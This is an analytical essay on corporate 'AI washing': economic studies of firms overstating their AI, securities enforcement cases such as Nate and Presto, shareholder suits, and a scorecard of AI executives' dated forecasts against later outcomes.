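For a company worth $10 billion, talking about AI adds about $25 million in market value over three days, while having AI staff brings no such immediate gain. Managers therefore have a reason to talk about AI whether or not they hire people to work on it.

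Li summarises the long-run results as showing that only walk goes with better returns, but in the table this pattern appears only after 270 days. At 180 days, talk still went with a significant gain and the evidence for walk was weak. In the newer poster, the gain from talk turns into a loss of 1.9% within a year, and the gain from walk is 9.3%, much less than the 25% in the table. The direction is the same in both versions, but the sizes are not reliable.

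The long-run figures also don't show that investors discovered an exaggeration and punished it. Li identified the firms without AI staff using data from the four quarters after the call, which nobody had on the day. A firm that runs into trouble may freeze hiring and lose value at the same time, whatever it had said about AI. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, another study of earnings calls, also found that investors overvalued firms for about three quarters after AI washing.

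Specialist investors seem less swayed by talk. An increase of one standard deviation in walk was associated with 0.28 more AI-focused funds holding a firm's shares. The same increase in talk was associated with only 0.05 more, and this association disappeared for firms with no AI staff over the next year.

### Executives with more at stake

If managers talk about AI to raise the share price, those who gain most from a higher price should talk about it most. Li tested this using delta, the dollars a chief executive gains when the company's shares rise by 1%. Li compared firms in the top fifth for delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

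Talk about AI rose by 0.878 standard deviations more at firms with high-delta chief executives than at other firms. Their AI staffing rose by only 0.035 standard deviations more, which is not statistically significant, so the gap between talk and staffing widened by 0.843 standard deviations more at these firms.

This is Li's best evidence about motive. ChatGPT's release was a shock from outside these firms, and the two groups had not been diverging in the year before it. But high-delta firms may also have differed in how much they could do with generative AI, and comparing each firm with its own past doesn't remove that difference. Delta is also an imperfect measure of short-term pressure. In Stein's model of managerial myopia, the pressure comes from shares a manager will sell soon, but delta also counts shares that a founder may keep for decades.

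Share offerings provide a more direct test of whether firms exaggerate to sell shares. According to Li's poster, firms that held an earnings call in the week before a share offering talked much more about AI on that call, without increasing their AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as strongly as at other times.

The financial explanation predicts this, and it is hard to attribute to a general fashion for AI. But an innocent explanation is that a firm raising money for an AI project may sensibly wait for the money before it hires anyone. Following the same firms' hiring for a year or two after the sale would help distinguish the two explanations.

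### Washing or hushing under competition

Strong rivals could push a firm either to exaggerate, to keep its investors, or to stay quiet about a good AI project. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) used annual reports from 3,862 US companies between 2011 and 2023 to test which effect is larger.

Barrios and colleagues (2025) had already identified AI washers as firms in the top third for AI disclosure and the bottom third for AI-skilled staff. That rule can't identify hushing. Ju instead compared each firm with companies that have similar products and ranked it by tenths, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), on how much it disclosed about past and current AI investment and on its share of AI-skilled staff. The gap is the disclosure rank minus the staff rank. A firm ranked 8 for disclosure and 3 for staff scores +5, which counts as washing. Reversing those ranks gives −5, which counts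 as hushing.

Because Ju's measure relies on ranking, it can show which firms exaggerate more than their peers, but not whether firms exaggerate overall. If every firm doubled its claims, the ranks and gaps would stay the same. This is a serious drawback because nearly everyone exaggerates in Kartik's model of lying, and Ju's measure would miss most of that exaggeration.

The gaps are also very wide, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 ranks. If the two rankings were completely unrelated and firms were spread evenly across them, it would be about 4.1. Ju found no significant relationship between how much firms disclosed and how many AI staff they had, which could mean that misleading disclosure is common or that the measures are noisy. Some noise is likely, because a firm that buys its AI from a supplier can use a lot of it with few AI specialists. Still, firms with the largest positive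 gaps faced a disproportionate share of lawsuits over AI washing, so the gaps do partly reflect misleading disclosure.

Ju measured competitive pressure as rivals' accumulated research spending, with closer rivals weighted more heavily, divided by the firm's own. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure was associated with an increase of 0.784 ranks in the gap between AI disclosure and AI staffing, or 14.9% of the gap's standard deviation. Firms under more pressure both disclosed more and employed more AI staff, but disclosure rose by more. The average effect was a modest shift towards AI washing.

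This could be misleading, because a firm that spends little on research automatically scores high on pressure and probably has few AI staff as well. Ju therefore looked for changes in pressure that the firm had not caused. Some US states give tax credits for research. When rivals in other states receive them, they do more research, while the firm's own tax bill stays the same. Ju used the credits to predict how much pressure each firm faced, and found that the predicted pressure widened the gap.

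Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrument, and it gives Ju's study the strongest causal design among these studies. The design works only if rivals' tax credits affect a firm's disclosures through competition and in no other way, which is plausible but impossible to prove. The newer abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race* adds AI breakthroughs as a second outside source of pressure, with the same result.

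The effect was stronger among firms whose shares trade easily and those that used more boilerplate language, which fits opportunism better than honest error. It was also stronger among the firms furthest ahead in AI investment and those furthest behind. It disappeared where firms had the most to lose by revealing information to rivals, as theory predicts. According to the newer abstract, firms that overstated their AI investment also raised more capital but ran less efficiently than firms that described it accurately.

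### Chinese firms short of money

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, examined about 2,300 Chinese listed firms outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025. Like Li, they found that a firm's talk did not predict its later investment. Among firms with tight finances, which have more reason to impress investors because they need outside money, more talk predicted slightly less investment. The largest coefficient was −0.022, for talk three quarters earlier.

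These results depend heavily on scores from an AI model. Wen and Guo multiplied the frequency of AI keywords by one plus an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. Qwen-VL, a model that processes both images and text, assigned the score by comparing a company's charts and slides with the surrounding text. Technical diagrams that matched the text scored near 0, and generic pictures beside grand claims scored near 1. On 500 documents, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of human annotators. That is good agreement, but the annotators, like the model, were judging the presentation, and a company with dull slides may still have a good AI system.

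The measure of action combines the types of patents a firm receives, its spending on software and data assets, and the share of pay that goes to technical research staff. A firm could score well on all of these with very little AI.

Share prices rose and then fell, as in Li's study. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk was associated with a gain of about 1.2% in the days around an earnings announcement. Wen and Guo flagged a firm as a washer if it was in the top 30% of its industry for AI talk and its investment over the next four quarters was below the median. Over 180 days, each additional standard deviation of AI talk was associated with returns 7.4 percentage points lower at the flagged firms than at the others.

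Hindsight is a bigger problem here than in Li's study. The investment used to identify washers happens over much the same months as the fall in their share prices, so the fall could even have caused the cut in investment. The result also depends a good deal on the visual model. Without its scores, the regression explained 19.5% of the variation, down from 27.8%.

Two further findings make honest failure a less likely explanation. Compared with others in their industry, firms that had talked a lot about AI but invested little in it before ChatGPT talked even more after its release and invested less. Chance alone would normally bring such extreme firms back towards the average. The firms that Wen and Guo flagged had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse in earlier years, but showed no sign of a related business afterwards.

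The Chinese evidence on whether firms make more AI claims before issuing shares is more limited. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites Anand and colleagues (2025) as showing that AI claims increase just before firms issue shares, but it doesn't test this itself. Its summaries of other research need checking, because it says Li measured what firms actually do with AI by research spending and patents, when Li used staff. The paper's own contribution is a program that looks for AI-washing in reports, images and videos. Wen and Guo trained and tested it partly on expert judgements and compared those labels with regulators' findings, but the program can't explain why firms exaggerate.

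Lenders may be slower than shareholders to notice exaggerated AI claims, but quicker once they have a reason to look. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classified Chinese firms as AI washers if they wrote more about AI than their AI patents would predict. These firms used to borrow more cheaply than others. After China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority in 2021, their borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other firms'.

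Average borrowing costs in the sample were 1.69%, so this is a noticeable change, but it mostly removed an advantage and did not leave washers paying more than other firms. Xu and colleagues compared both groups before and after the plan, which rules out fixed differences between them but not other changes around 2021 that affected the groups differently. Patents are also a poor measure for firms that keep their methods secret or buy AI from others.

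### Good news about the future

Much of what executives say about AI is a forecast. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls from 2000 to 2025, using a small language model to classify each sentence about productivity. Around 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, and around 95% described productivity as rising. Both figures were about 75% for the other sentences. This optimism may be justified, because a technology that is still spreading should bring most of its gains later, but nobody could test it when the executives spoke.

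According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026), Strauss and colleagues examined over 7,800 corporate filings and found that about two thirds of AI disclosures stressed benefits but omitted significant risks, such as service outages. This is some evidence that firms understate dangers, though mostly to the business rather than to the public.

### From users of AI to its builders

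None of these results comes from a frontier developer, so applying them to frontier developers is an inference. Li left out technology companies, and so did Wen and Guo in their study of share prices. Ju included them but analysed them together with other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the periods studied, so they had no public earnings calls to analyse.

These findings may not apply to AI developers, because the main test would make no sense for them. Li asks whether a firm that talks about AI employs people to work on it, and nobody doubts that Anthropic does. The studies measure whether firms overstate their investment in AI, so a developer could get the highest score on this test and still exaggerate what its models can do, which is what developers are suspected of. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, whereas they can seldom inspect a manufacturer's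 internal AI project.

After ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI on earnings calls increased more than fivefold. In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) asked whether this was "cheap talk". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of their work, capital and research spending did not appear to have risen to match at that point. The largest technology companies have since spent as much as their talk implied.

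The results for 2025 were different from those for earlier years. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) sorted public companies by how positively and how often they spoke about AI (this is Huiyu Li, not the Li who wrote *AI Washing*). In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by the positive firms grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. The positive firms contributed 11 points of growth in physical investment, and 10 of those came from the very largest companies, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the smaller positive firms hardly raised their investment.

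So talk about AI and spending on it went together at the companies building AI infrastructure and much less so elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect if Li's result applied to users of AI and not to builders. It also suggests that researchers can mistake a delay for an empty promise if their data end too early, and Li's end in mid-2024. But heavy spending shows only that a company, or whoever finances it, believes in the technology, not that the company's claims about its models are accurate.

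Incentives are the best reason to expect developers to exaggerate too. Each of Anthropic's founders had a delta of about $200 million at the offer price. Developers often sell very large amounts of shares, and Li found the most talk just before share offerings. Developers also face intense technological competition, which in Ju's study had a stronger effect among the firms furthest ahead. OpenAI's difficulty in filling its funding round in late 2026 made its position more like that of the Chinese firms with tight finances, though on a very different scale.

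The findings about motive therefore apply to AI developers better than the findings about empty talk do. A high stake in the share price, an approaching share sale and strong rivals probably push developers to make bigger claims, as they seem to push other firms. The findings are a weaker guide to how far those claims exceed the truth, because developers' products face tests that a manufacturer's AI plans do not.

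## What regulators and courts have punished

Cases brought by regulators and prosecutors are the most direct evidence that some executives knowingly overstated their AI. They can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, so they can often learn what managers knew when they spoke, which researchers can't see by comparing a firm's words with its staffing. However, much overstatement is legal in the United States, and the law also punishes some claims that the speaker may have believed.

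### What makes an AI claim fraud

The main rules, Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, prohibit misleading investors in connection with the sale of shares. They apply to private companies as well as listed ones, as Nisli explains in an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, so a founder can break them by misleading venture capital funds in a pitch meeting.

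The statement has to be false, or misleading because of what it leaves out. It also has to be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The other requirements depend on who brings the case and under which rule.

| Who brings the case | State of mind to prove | Must investors have relied on the claim or lost money? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders, under Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | Yes, both, and the falsehood must have caused the loss |
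| Shareholders, under Section 11, for a false registration statement | None, if they sue the company itself | Usually no reliance, but damages depend on a fall in the share price |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | No |
| The SEC, under Section 17(a)(2) | Negligence | No |
| Prosecutors, for criminal securities fraud | Wilful deception, beyond reasonable doubt | No |

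The prospectus is part of the registration statement, so shareholders can sue the company over it under Section 11 without proving that anyone lied, but they must show that their shares came from that offering.

Courts dismiss suits over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "Breakthrough capabilities", the phrase Singapore's sovereign wealth fund used about Anthropic, would almost certainly qualify. A claim that an app completes 93% of orders without human help would not be puffery, because someone could check it by counting the orders. Nisli notes that the line is much harder to draw when a company has exaggerated something real than when it has made something up.

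The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts more protection. Shareholders lose a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

The statute explicitly excludes initial public offerings from this protection and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic therefore had no statutory protection for the forecasts in its prospectus, and OpenAI has none for what it tells investors in its private funding rounds. Now that Anthropic is public, it can claim the protection for forecasts on its earnings calls. The statute limits only private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a protected forecast.

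Companies have some protection even without the statute, because courts had already developed a similar doctrine under which specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. An executive who sincerely believes that AI will soon match human researchers isn't lying if that turns out to be wrong. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it leaves out facts about how little basis the speaker had for it.

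Similar rules apply when companies understate dangers. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) describes a shareholder suit against the clothing retailer Gap. The company had warned investors that it might misjudge demand, and the shareholders alleged that it already had. A federal appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in May 2026 because every clothing retailer runs that risk, but it distinguished such warnings from those about more specific risks. On that reasoning, an AI developer could probably warn that its models may make mistakes without listing the mistakes they had already made. A warning that hackers might steal a model would be harder to defend if they had already stolen it.

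### People doing the machine's work

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build an app that would complete purchases on any shop's website. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger told an investor in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites Nate's customers used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all the orders by hand.

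In June 2021, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate finished selling about $34 million of shares that month, on top of $8 million from two funds in 2020, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors. Those investors lost everything they put in.

An employee of at least one fund bought something through the app before the fund invested, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete promptly. Buyers therefore need more than a working demonstration of an AI product if the seller controls how the work gets done.

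A news article in The Information first cast public doubt on Nate's AI in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025, and prosecutors announced an indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). *The First Real Test* (June 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls his case the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court had set a status conference for November 5. The allegations were still untested in mid-2026.

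Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, then entered every order. A later version still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

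Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so it treated orders typed in by workers in Manila as automated. In January 2023, an executive objected that Presto was advertising this accuracy to investors although "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto later disclosed that its technology averaged 85%, even by its own measure. Until September 2022, every system it had installed ran on another company's AI, which Presto had described as "our technology".

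The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 under the negligence rule, so it didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors. It ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto received roughly $59 million from two share sales while it was making the misleading statements.

Presto's percentages are more relevant to frontier developers than Nate's because Presto had some working speech recognition and chose a definition that made the technology look far more capable than it was. A developer could mislead people in the same way with a test score, for example by leaving out how many attempts the model had or how much help it got.

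### When AI was only part of the lie

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the firm lacked the capabilities it described. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

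Joonko, a recruitment startup, claimed to use AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC (2024) charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The AI claims played a smaller part in the case than the label lawyers often give it, "AI washing", suggests. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* that the SEC objected to claims about "seven different AI algorithms", while the criminal indictment didn't mention any specific AI claim. The indictment relied on false statements about customers and revenue, backed by a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders.

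Raz pleaded guilty to securities fraud in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reports that the false claims were about customers and revenue. Gilad (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reported that Raz was awaiting sentence and faced up to 20 years in prison. The plea therefore proves that an AI founder lied to investors, but it provides little evidence about Joonko's algorithms.

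The conviction of Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of Kubient, raises the same difficulty. Kubient sold software called KAI, which was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. When the company went public, its offering documents said that KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data. Roberts pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day, but prosecutors described the scheme as accounting fraud. The case also shows that legal liability doesn't guarantee an honest prospectus.

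Ramil Palafox received the heaviest sentence, 20 years, from a federal court in February 2026. His company, PGI Global, ran a Ponzi scheme that used AI mainly as a sales pitch, advertising an AI trading platform that did not exist. Nisli reports that Palafox raised about $198 million, took more than $57 million for personal expenses and paid earlier investors with money from new ones.

GenesisAI is the most useful case for judging forecasts. The company was building an online marketplace for AI products and raised over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 small investors. According to the SEC (2026), it projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, although its marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. It also advertised a customer waitlist that didn't exist. In August 2026, the SEC filed settled charges that GenesisAI and its founder, Archil Cheishvili,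 had negligently misled investors.

Cheishvili agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000, plus about $9,000 in interest. That is about 2% of what investors put in. The case shows that the SEC will punish a forecast with no reasonable basis even without proof of intent, but the penalty was a weak deterrent.

The settled cases are weaker evidence than the guilty pleas, because the SEC never had to prove its allegations in court. A company may settle because fighting the case would cost more than the fine. The SEC also used to bar settling defendants from publicly denying the charges, so their silence revealed little. The law firm Nutter (2026) notes that the SEC dropped this policy in May 2026, so outsiders can now learn slightly more when a defendant settles without denying the charges.

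### What shareholders are suing over

Private lawsuits are more common and involve much larger companies. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. In a class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period.

The category of AI-related suits is broad. It includes suits against companies that develop AI models, make products used in AI infrastructure or use AI in their business, as long as the allegations concern AI, including undisclosed risks of using it. Of the 15 suits, seven concerned AI development and five concerned data centres. A suit over a data centre's electricity supply could therefore count as AI-related even if the shareholder doesn't dispute any claim about what AI can do.

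AI suits made up 13% of securities class actions of the main types but 73% of the alleged losses. Cornerstone measures these losses in two ways. For the AI suits, the fall in companies' market value when the alleged truth came out totaled $385 billion, and the fall from their highest value during the period covered by each suit totaled $1,349 billion.

Two suits accounted for $1,235 billion of that second figure. Without them, the AI share of the losses drops from 73% to about 18%, much closer to the AI share of the suits. In Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, made a similar point about the influence of a few large cases. The totals also include share-price declines unrelated to the alleged falsehoods, and Cornerstone warns against treating the totals as a measure of liability or damages.

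In June 2025, a shareholder sued Apple in a California federal court (*Tucker v. Apple*) over the much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, that it had presented at its developers' conference in June 2024. The complaint alleges that Apple led investors to expect the new features to help sell the iPhone 16, although it had no working prototype and couldn't reasonably believe they would be ready for that phone. In March 2025, Apple delayed some of the features until 2026. When the shareholder sued, Apple's shares had fallen almost a quarter from their December 2024 peak, a loss of about $900 billion.

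The law gives an established company like Apple considerable protection for forecasts, such as a promised release date. The shareholders' stronger argument is that Apple misled them about a present fact, since investors may take a presentation of new features to mean that the features already work. They would also have to prove that Apple's executives knew the features didn't work yet or recklessly ignored the problem. They would then have to separate the Siri delay's effect on the share price from other causes, including the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025.

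Shareholders rarely get to prove such claims to a jury. Only three securities class actions reached a verdict in the first half of 2026, and none had gone to trial in 2025. Shareholders won one of the three, against Elon Musk, over statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. He made the statements while trying to buy the company, so he stood to gain from a lower share price. The case was not about AI, but it shows that a jury can hold one of the AI industry's most powerful people liable for a misleading statement.

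Most other suits end in dismissal or settlement. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 dismissals and 39 settlements in the first half of 2026, using counts from two different firms. The median settlement was $20 million, and half of the settlements took longer than 3.7 years. At that pace, a typical suit from early 2026 that settles would do so around the end of 2029. Until then, the rise in AI suits mostly shows that AI companies' shares are now valuable enough to cause very large losses when they fall.

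### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry it had begun that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

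Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and might lead it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. The agency's subpoenas mainly demand information about safety and privacy, so its inquiry is more likely to show whether developers understated dangers than whether they exaggerated what their models can do. It may also find nothing wrong.

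### Why the leading developers are missing

None of the SEC and criminal cases above is against a frontier developer. One explanation is that these companies don't tell lies like Nate's. Millions of people use their products, so a model that secretly relied on workers in a call centre would fail almost at once. Large companies also have lawyers who check their public statements, whereas Presto had no established process for reviewing its filings. These are good reasons to doubt that developers invent abilities for products already on sale, but they are less reassuring about unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

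A less flattering explanation is that developers overstate in ways the law allows. The punished companies made false claims about things investigators could count, such as orders, customers and revenue. An executive can get much of the same effect with investors by calling a model revolutionary or predicting what it will do in three years. Forecasts can also be punished, as GenesisAI's was, but few are as baseless as its forecast of $250 million in revenue from a marketplace that never worked.

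Some frauds may not have come to light. Nisli points out that the SEC doesn't routinely review the documents private companies use to raise money, so it depends heavily on investors and whistleblowers. Investors have little reason to complain while their shares are rising in value, and they can't recover damages for a loss they haven't had. Saniger and Raz faced charges only after their companies had closed. On this view, years of rising valuations would have hidden any exaggeration at OpenAI and Anthropic.

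Regulators may also prefer small, easy cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted 122 SEC enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, down from 146 a year earlier, although it attributed the drop partly to leadership changes and saw activity rising by June. The SEC has pursued bigger technology companies before. It charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which had raised more than $700 million privately, and the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million after its founder, Trevor Milton, promoted a video of a prototype that was only rolling downhill. Milton also faced criminal charges, and President Trump later pardoned him.

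The SEC's cases against Theranos and Nikola are strong evidence that neither size nor private ownership puts a company beyond its reach. The first two explanations are more convincing, and they are consistent with each other. A developer with a working product has much more to gain from bold claims about its next product than from crude lies about the current one. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that developers have been honest, because few of their claims have been subject to the conditions that usually lead to a case.

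Anthropic's listing changes those conditions. If its shares fell well below the offer price, buyers would have a loss to sue over, and under Section 11 they wouldn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a judge let the suit proceed, the shareholders' lawyers could demand the company's internal messages and compare what its staff knew about the models with what it told investors in the prospectus.

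## How the leading companies' claims have turned out

Courts have tested few of frontier developers' claims, but many of those claims came with dates, and some of the dates have passed. Since early 2025, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, although several of the executives' boldest predictions still failed. This progress has made the usual complaint about the claims harder to defend. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), for example, argued that technology leaders had promised incredible advances within a few years when ChatGPT arrived, and were promising the same thing two years later.

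### Forecasts scored in bulk

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, though Todd thinks only by a little.

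Several of the forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts who answer questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set it up to replace bold claims with testable predictions, and describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He scores forecasts by comparing a group's typical answer, or his own, with the latest result.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
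| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
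| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on the first two rows, so the typical forecaster did even worse. The last row is the most extreme. The researchers answered in December 2024, and less than two years later AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

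He blames two mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. The same progress that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% can later raise it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

The first mistake is a reason not to count these results as separate evidence. If everyone underestimates one underlying trend, they will get a dozen questions wrong at once. A single slowdown could have made the same people look too optimistic on all of them.

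The choice of questions matters too, because developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, which may therefore improve faster than other measures. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. But in a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI, a research group, analysed with two other organisations, the median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the results. The respondents probably followed AI closely, and they had to look only one year ahead.

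Todd's verdict on company leaders is less solid than his verdict on the panels, because panel members all answer the same questions with numbers, while executives choose what to predict, how to word it and whether to give a date. His rule of thumb is that whatever executives predicted for six months' time happened in six to 18 months. He calls that slightly too optimistic, but at the far end things took three times as long as predicted. The delay hardly matters to someone planning a few months ahead. If long forecasts slip by the same proportion, something an investor expects in three years would take nine, but 18 months of data is too little to tell whether they do.

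He also has a stake in the result. In March 2025, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the chief executives' hype. Finding that he had been too cautious helps his case, though he lists his misses in some detail.

The scenario *AI 2027* is a useful comparison because its authors published many numerical predictions with dates, then checked them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was far too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,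 when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's count.

### What named executives predicted

Collections of striking quotations make the industry look much worse. The writer jessicata, who gathers AI predictions on the forum LessWrong every year, found that most predictions about 2025 had expected too much, and noted that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to have high expectations. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had listed one hit and four misses by August 2026. It logs the "loudest" predictions and relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about executives in general.

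The table below gives each leader's best-known failed prediction and, where there is one, a prediction that came true. Each prediction had to have a date and describe something outsiders could recognise. Because this selection method guarantees both hits and misses, readers can't use the table to work out how often these leaders are right. The last row is a statement by Altman's company, and Huang's forecast is still open because it runs to 2029.

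| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem "like a generally well educated human" in two or three years | August 2026 | Came true |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2024 | In five years, AI will "do well on every single one" of the tests people can think of | March 2029 | Open |
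| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
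| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Came true, and was much too cautious |

Amodei's forecast about code is the most disputed, because he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. jessicata graded it false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, since a short script can generate any number of them. A commenter replied that lines are the natural measure of an amount of code. Amodei may have meant code at Anthropic, but a reader linked to an evaluation that concluded the forecast had failed even there.

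AI has since come much closer to what Amodei described. By October 2026, it wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), but about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute. Amodei had been talking about jobs, and many listeners took him to mean that programmers would soon have little to do. If he meant that, his forecast was wrong by much more than a year. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, but newspapers mostly left that out.

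Musk's predictions about self-driving cars have the worst record here. In 2016, he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019, he predicted a million robotaxis, and in July 2020 he said he was confident that Tesla would complete the basic functions for full autonomy that year. None of these predictions came true on time.

Elon Musk's forecast in January 2025 was much closer. He expected Tesla to launch "unsupervised" driving as a paid service in Austin that June. Tesla did start a paid service there that month, but the fleet was tiny and each car carried an employee who could step in. In July, he predicted that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, which it did not. Tesla doesn't train the most capable general models, but Musk also runs xAI, which does, and he has made similar predictions about its field.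 In 2025, he expected AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". That gives him until the end of 2026, but Google DeepMind still needs human programmers, which suggests that this forecast will fail too.

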